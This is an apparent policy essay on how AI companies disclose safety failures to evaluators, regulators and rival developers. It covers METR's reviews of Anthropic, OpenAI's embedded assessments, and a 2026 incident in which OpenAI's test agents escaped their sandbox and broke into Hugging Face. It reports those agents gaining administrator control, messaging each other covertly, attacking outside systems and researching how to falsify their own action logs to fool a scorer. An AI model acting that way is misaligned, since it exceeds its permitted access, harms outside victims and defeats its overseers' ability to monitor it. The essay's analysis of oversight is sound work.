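METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the February 2026 report, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. Evidently, an evaluator can get a company to revise its account without having the power to order it to.

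METR's October review examined misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

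So anyone relying on the public version would have overrated the monitoring. Because Anthropic left METR's review unredacted, readers learned that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse. This is useful to a regulator with the power to ask Anthropic for more, but less so to another developer, which needs to know how the monitoring failed before it can check its own.

The November findings about AI research at Anthropic show a smaller gap between versions. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor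 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR had the right to say whether any finding depended significantly on material Anthropic had redacted.

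The assessment behind these findings involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A review of one company can't settle which explanation is right, though similar access at a second developer might help.

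A parliamentary committee also failed to get the redacted evidence. In November, the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information in a reply dated 4 December. White said the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

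That is a serious reason to withhold details of how a company speeds up its research, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a fault in a logging system, because knowing about the fault wouldn't help B build a more powerful model. An agreement could therefore let a company redact research methods more freely than safety failures.

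### Evaluators who work inside the company

Under Anthropic's October terms for METR, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a report on a Ukrainian news site (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

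The company has given up its veto over what this team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. If A had signed these terms, it would have struggled to keep a simple account of its logging fault out of METR's report. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

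Preparing material for an outside evaluator can also reveal failures before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. If that partner also built tests for other developers, those developers would have had good reason to check for the same mistake.

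OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The arrangement may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

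Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about any such model. If A's agent were an internal one, this restriction alone would keep the fault from the public. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to any regulator, so people with some authority over the company would know about the fault.

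Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under an unusual condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the invented case, an engineer noticed the gap in A's logs by luck. If that engineer had mentioned it to an evaluator over lunch, the evaluator would have needed the company's attestation or the logs themselves to publish it, and the logs are missing the relevant part. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

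| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Most capable internal models; information on internal use and monitoring | Any non-public information about itself | Whether redactions mattered to METR's conclusions |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether each redaction was justified |
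| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information; staff conversations that no one attests to or confirms | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

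METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR therefore has agreements with two leading rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, and could in principle notice the same fault at both. It is less clear whether METR could act on this, since telling OpenAI about an unpublished fault at Anthropic would presumably breach its duties to Anthropic. But an evaluator who has seen a monitor fail at one company will tend to check for the same failure first at the next, and it is hard to see how a contract could prevent that. Goodfire's work is further from oversight because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

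These differences make the evaluators' reports hard to compare. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests may matter most for learning across companies. If a second team can run the same test at another company, a regulator can compare the results without having to trust each team's judgment.

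Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards from evaluators' judgments if outsiders can't examine the basis for them. Evaluators rely heavily on judgment because the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still immature and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. The argument seems right, and it counts against arrangements that protect an evaluator's conclusions but let the company remove the evidence.

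The blogger SE Gyges doubts the judgments themselves. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's financial ties to the companies are weaker. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it used free computing credits, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It still depends on companies for access, and its caveats about the pilot suggest that this dependence matters more.

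### Government institutes

Government testers often work on similar terms. The UK AI Security Institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so Anthropic could decline to submit its latest one in September. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has also relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In the announcement, the institute promised the companies feedback on safety but did not say what it could publish. Its publications and those of its British counterpart are a better guide to that.

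Both institutes have named models they had tested. In late 2024 they published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In August 2026 the British institute named Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in an account of a serious failure. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time but no longer is.

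Publication let outsiders connect this failure with the four that Anthropic had found in its own records. One tester had allowed internet access on purpose and the other by mistake, but in both cases a model had acted against real targets during a hacking exercise. Any developer that runs such exercises could check its own set-up without asking Anthropic or the institute for confidential details.

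The British institute has also published results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. These labels let readers see whether a model that failed one test also failed another, but not which company made it. In December 2025 the institute published a trends report that pooled tests of more than 30 models. It reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested.

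When every system shares a weakness, a regulator hardly needs their names, because it can tell all developers to look for the problem. Names matter more when two models out of five share a fault, because the regulator has to find those two, and their customers can't tell whether they should worry. Pooling results also hides whether a particular company has fixed the problems the institute found the year before.

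Companies publish some of the institutes' findings themselves. In its 2025 survey response, OpenAI said it reported the findings of the US and UK institutes and other outside testers "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. This gets some results to the public quickly, but the company decides which ones are relevant.

An institute needs none of these agreements to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's weights. The institute can run the model on its own computers, and the developer has no confidential access to withdraw after a bad result. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. It named the models in its published results and compared them with named American models.

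Such tests can reveal faults that other companies share. But an institute can't learn from a downloaded model how the developer uses it internally, what the developer's monitors fail to catch or which near misses the developer's engineers have seen. A's fault involved both an agent's behaviour and a weakness in A's logging software. An institute with the weights might have reproduced the behaviour in its own set-up, but it could not have learned that it had already occurred at A.

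Private evaluators also have links to governments. METR is partnering with the British institute, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Officials can therefore draw on METR's experience of several companies, for example when deciding what to ask in a horizontal review. But they presumably can't get the confidential facts behind that experience unless the company concerned agrees. The AI Office could ask for those facts itself under the AI Act, and a general hint from METR about where to look might help a great deal.

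### The companies' own exchange

Developers can also warn each other directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

This is the only arrangement in this section designed to let one developer warn another. If A and B were both members, A could tell B in February how its agent had switched off the logs, without waiting for an evaluator's report or telling the public anything. A would probably speak more freely to a few companies with the same problem than to a journalist or a regulator. But B is also a competitor, and A might not want B to know how badly A's monitoring had failed.

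As announced, the exchange includes member companies but not governments. A member could brief a government separately, and would have to report any event that met a legal definition of an incident. A's near miss probably met no such definition. A and B could therefore both know about the fault by February while developers outside the Forum and regulators did not.

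## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what each overseer learned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. US and European authorities and outside researchers later looked into the incident, so it is possible to trace what most of them learned and whether anyone was required to tell them.

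| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | How, and under what power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems | Its own detection |
| 16 July | The public | An AI agent of unknown origin had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's voluntary announcement |
| By 20 July | The FBI | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Hugging Face contacted it |
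| 20 July | OpenAI | Its own agents were probably responsible | An internal alert, then comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack | OpenAI's voluntary announcement |
| After 20 July | EU AI Office | OpenAI's account of the incident | OpenAI's notice, which the AI Act may or may not have required |
| 29 July to 16 August | METR and Redwood Research | How the agents behaved, mainly from 7 to 13 July | An agreement with OpenAI |
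| 5 August | The public | Unauthorised activity had begun in May | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 10 August | California legislators | The state's view that SB 53 did not require a report | A state official's testimony |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's fuller account, and METR and Redwood's findings | OpenAI's choice, and its agreement with the investigators |
| Mid-September | The public | Agents had also probed Hugging Face for weaknesses in May | An independent researcher, through Reuters |
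| 30 September | A US Senate subcommittee | Witnesses' accounts, but not that of OpenAI's chief executive | A hearing he declined to attend |
| By early December | EU AI Office | OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about their incidents | Formal requests, sent by mid-October |

### The first week

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whose agent was responsible. According to The Decoder, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models had carried out the attack. The FBI therefore first heard of a crime by an unknown attacker, and had no reason yet to suspect a safety failure at a frontier developer.

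OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how the company found out. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led staff to suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies identified the attacker within a day of comparing their evidence. No confidentiality rule stopped them from talking to each other, and OpenAI announced the result on 21 July. But Fortune (2026) reported three days later that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

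OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They shut it down and told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, but the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

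These warnings are real counterparts to developer A's near miss, except that the near misses and the accident happened at the same company, which still failed to connect them in time. A reporting law that covered near misses might not have helped much either. California's 15-day deadline, counted from 5 July, would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 8 July, leaving officials three days to read the report and act before the compromise began. A report on the May activity would have been much more useful, since even under the 15-day rule it would have arrived by about 10 June.

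### California and Washington

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says OpenAI had no duty to report because nobody had suffered injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason seems right, but the second is less clear. The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the law's deception clause might still have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI.

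METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that agents did extensive research into falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. But the agents mostly wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, though Snow gave it 16 days before this evidence became public.

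California may still learn more, because its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

In Washington, a White House official said on 23 July that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress mostly wrote letters. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, among other things, and on 31 August the company referred him to its conference talk, its published reports and METR's findings. Casar called this insufficient in a follow-up letter because OpenAI had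 not released the logs. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Hawley's subcommittee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to its hearing on 30 September, but he declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Witnesses described the attack, and senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Hawley argued that AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, but a company can refuse an invitation. Lawmakers' complaints suggest that they had obtained little beyond what OpenAI had already published.

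Information could also come out through the courts. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". If the case reaches pre-trial discovery, OpenAI might have to produce internal documents, but they would go to the plaintiffs, not to a regulator.

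### METR and Redwood's investigation

OpenAI let three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices. They planned to stay two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about the data and then to provide more of it, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unredacted reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

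The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation, its planned remedies, or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. An overseer concerned about other developers would have especially wanted answers about safeguards and wider patterns.

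OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, gives the period as 7 to 13 July in a summary that shares the report's title. Either way, the investigation left out the May warnings and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to print thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than a hundred. As in its four-company pilot, METR certified that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The statement helps readers judge the answers to the seven questions, but it can't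 show what the investigators would have found if they had been able to ask other questions.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The other model, an internal research prototype, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either.

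Critics object that OpenAI set these terms. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures, including what the company knew and when. In a published letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) expressed concern about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

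METR thinks the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" because OpenAI brought outsiders in during its own investigation, answered their questions and gave them more data on request. METR acknowledges that its wish not to deter other companies from doing the same affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The access seems to have produced independent findings. OpenAI reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face in search of solutions to their test, but the investigators concluded that the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agreement is a much weaker precedent for scope, because it kept outsiders from examining how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI had the most reason to present itself favourably on that subject, and readers had to rely on its own account of May and June.

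That account soon looked incomplete. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed that one user's credential was stolen that day, and said this meant it had disclosed the event. Researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the July attack.

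Hugging Face could publish its own findings without OpenAI's permission. Its technical account, published on 29 July, included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report came four weeks later. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it contained neither code nor the specific prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Other developers therefore got some of the most specific public evidence from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack.

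### Did the EU's reporting duty apply?

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Its notice may have been early or informal. In September OpenAI filed a separate report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* called this the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent that report, so outsiders can't judge whether it met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

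Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP sets out the main obstacles to such a requirement. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 relates to market access. OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. On this reading, OpenAI's notice was voluntary.

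Herbosch, by contrast, argues that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One fact in favour of a duty to report is that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. That may be enough, but it would be a strange basis for the duty, because if OpenAI had run the same test on the prototype alone, Hugging Face could have suffered the same damage and this argument would not have applied.

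The AI Office acted before lawyers had settled the question. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Supplying incomplete information can now lead to a fine. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

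By 6 December the Commission had received replies from both companies and was still assessing them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would breach a different duty, so a case on those grounds might not resolve the reporting question.

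### Comparing OpenAI's case with Anthropic's

In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A misconfigured test caused those incidents, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in software meant to contain them. But both companies ran hacking tests from which models could reach real targets, and neither stopped the activity before it affected outsiders. A useful comparison would cover how each company monitored its tests and why the monitoring failed.

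The AI Office was in the best position to make that comparison. It had power over both companies, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. If the office asked every provider the same questions, it was conducting something close to a horizontal review. But the unit with these powers had only 36 staff in August, according to The Next Web. The office sent the requests about three months after the attack, and Article 78 limits what it can disclose from the answers.

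Other overseers could make only part of the comparison. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, the UK AI Security Institute reported two unsanctioned actions by agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in addition to the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The institute could compare how the models behaved under its own conditions, but it had no power to demand either company's internal records. METR dealt with both companies that August, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of a wider pattern. METR mentioned only in a footnote to its report that other companies' agents had also set up improvised message boards.

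California had no compulsory incident reports to compare. Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover the Anthropic incidents or a case in which Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Press accounts of the EU's follow-up mention OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, so it is unclear whether the AI Office has comparable answers from all three companies.

### If there had been no outside victim

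If the agents had reached the internet but not broken into anyone's systems, OpenAI would probably still have discovered some of their activity, because the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure. But Hugging Face would have had nothing to announce, and outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack gives some idea of what it might have said. When agents took over its internal server in early July, it told JFrog about the software flaw but didn't tell the public about the agents' behaviour until a month later, after the attack had become news. In a similar case, outside researchers found agents that had used the German wiki for two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees learned their own agents were responsible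 for activity involving the software repository RubyGems only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found it.

There were probably other incidents. Senator Blumenthal's letter, as reproduced by Capitol Releases, quotes an OpenAI staffer who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

Companies do disclose some failures without an outside victim forcing them to. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records. But in these cases too, the models had left the company's systems, so someone outside might have noticed eventually. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.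 OpenAI promised in September to produce a disclosure framework.

Without a victim, the legal duties would also have been weaker. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and California concluded that even the real attack fell below its threshold. METR's investigation, the congressional letters and the lawsuit all followed public disclosure. The regular summaries of risk from internal use that California requires might have mentioned the escape, but OpenAI would have written them.

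## How company consent distorts the evidence

Under a disclosure framework like the one OpenAI has promised, companies would probably still decide which failures outsiders hear about. Their choices affect how soon an overseer can notice a shared fault and how serious the typical failure appears.

The case of developers A and B has a real counterpart among airlines. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided flying into a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The pilots told United's new anonymous reporting programme that the approach procedure was ambiguous, and United's other pilots learned of the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US air safety, also heard about it, according to CALLBACK's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an article in NASA's air-safety newsletter. But there was no established way to warn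 other airlines quickly. Six weeks later, a Trans World Airlines crew flew the same approach and hit the mountain. All 85 passengers and seven crew members died, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

After the crash, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared its near miss only within the company, so NASA's two accounts differ on whether the FAA knew about it.

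United's report contained the warning that TWA's pilots needed. But often a single event looks like bad luck, and an overseer suspects a common fault only when a similar event follows.

### Waiting for a second event

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain type of failure happens 0.5 times a year on average at each developer. Suppose also that the failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that the average rate is constant and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. If an overseer's file receives μ events a year on average, the probability that it receives at least two in a given year is:

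P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ)

Here e^(−μ) is the probability of no events and μ × e^(−μ) is the probability of exactly one. If n developers each have λ events a year and release each event with probability q, then μ = n × λ × q.

| File (all numbers illustrative) | Average events a year (μ) | Chance of at least two in a year | Average wait for the second event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
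| One developer, every event | 0.5 | 9% | 4 years |
| Five developers, every event | 2.5 | 71% | Just under 10 months |
| Five developers, each event released with probability 0.4 | 1.0 | 26% | 2 years |

Pooling helps a great deal with rare events, which is why banks pool their loss records. But at a release probability of 0.4, five developers' files provide only as much evidence as complete files from two.

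Some of these repeats would happen at the same company. The chance that at least two companies appear in the file within a year is 65% if companies release every event and 22% if they release each event with probability 0.4. Reports from only one developer can never show that other companies share a fault, however long the overseer waits.

The calculation assumes that failures at different developers are independent, and that decisions to disclose them are too. Neither assumption is very realistic. Developers copy each other's methods and may use the same software or testing contractors, so a fault might appear at several of them in one year and at none in the next. If every developer's failure rate is 1 a year in half of all years and zero in the other half, the long-run average is still 0.5, but the three probabilities in the table become 13%, 48% and 30%. Pooling still helps here, but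 less than before, and the consent requirement does less damage.

### Which events companies release

The example so far assumes that companies release events at random. In practice, a company has more reason to withhold a severe failure than a minor one. Suppose developers have 80 minor events and 20 severe ones, and release 90% of the minor events and 30% of the severe ones. The overseer then receives reports of 72 minor events and six severe ones. Severe events make up 20% of all events but about 8% of those released.

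Collecting more reports would not correct this. With a hundred times as many events, the overseer would receive 7,200 minor reports and 600 severe ones, and the severe share would still be about 8%. Only the random error would shrink, with the 95% margin of error falling from about six percentage points to about 0.6, so the overseer would become much more confident in the wrong estimate.

To correct the figure, the overseer would need to know that companies were three times as likely to release a minor event as a severe one, but the released reports don't contain that information. Companies that released everything would produce an identical file if only 8% of their events were severe. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid statistical conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling,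 in which items are selected at random with known odds. When disclosure needs consent, companies choose which reports to release, and outsiders don't know how likely each report was to be released.

Changes in how much companies disclose can also hide a trend. If severe events double from 10 one year to 20 the next while the share disclosed falls from 60% to 30%, a regulator sees six in both years.

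The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) shows that having many reports does little to make them representative. ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, but the FAA still advises against using them in general to determine distributions or trends. One reason is that the perceived severity of an incident may influence whether anyone reports it. Analysts then select which reports enter the database, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% do.

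In aviation, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Reporters get limited immunity from penalties, so a pilot who has broken a rule has an extra reason to file. AI reports could overrepresent both the most and the least serious failures. A law like SB 53 compels companies to report mainly catastrophes, while the failures they volunteer may be mostly minor. Combining the two sets would not produce a representative sample, because moderately serious failures could be missing from both.

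### Anonymised and coarse summaries

If a regulator's annual summary lists two incidents in which "an agent disabled monitoring", a reader can't tell whether or how they are related. A developer and its customer may have reported the same event, or one company may have had the same fault twice. Two companies may share a fault, in which case every developer needs a warning. Or the incidents may share only the category, for example if one agent exploited a software flaw and the other used a password that an engineer had left in a file.

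Someone who sees the original reports may be able to match related incidents. NASA staff combine several reports of the same event into one record before they remove the identifying details and destroy the originals. The FAA notes that until 1995 they also removed the make and model of the aircraft, which must have made it harder for outside readers to spot a fault in one type of plane. The name of a model or a monitoring tool could matter just as much in an AI report. Even with full details, matching may be difficult. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what reports of security incidents involving AI agents should contain. It lists how to determine whether an incident generalises as an open research question.

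Anonymous totals also prevent an overseer from following a company over time. If one company's incidents fall from six to two while another's rise from two to six, the total is eight in both years. Averages can also mislead when the participants change. Five companies with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 incidents have an average of four, but if the company with eight drops out, the average falls to three although no company has improved. These counts are illustrative, but the problem could affect METR's four-company assessment, which METR tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026.

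A count also needs a denominator, a measure of the activity that produced the incidents. Suppose reported incidents double from 10 to 20 in a year. The rate has also doubled if agents worked a million hours in both years, but it has halved if their hours rose from one million to four million. Companies sometimes publish a usable denominator, as Anthropic did when it said how many transcripts it had searched for break-ins.

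NASA had several of these problems with a survey of pilots in the early 2000s. It had promised them confidentiality, and at first it refused a freedom-of-information request for the data. After the refusal attracted publicity, it released redacted versions in 2007 and 2008. A chapter of the 2009 assessment, the National Academies' *The Redacted Data and Their Limitations*, describes what researchers lost:

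- Both versions gave only the year of each interview. This hid seasonal patterns, such as more bird strikes in summer, and made it hard to judge whether a change in safety procedures had worked.
- The 2007 version did not link pilots' answers about safety events to the number of flights they had made, so researchers couldn't calculate rates for events where flights were the right denominator. It also replaced unusually high counts with lower ones.
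- The 2008 version included all 26,168 responses but split them into more than 100 files and shuffled the records in each. Researchers could no longer see whether one pilot had reported several kinds of event, or had given implausible answers throughout.

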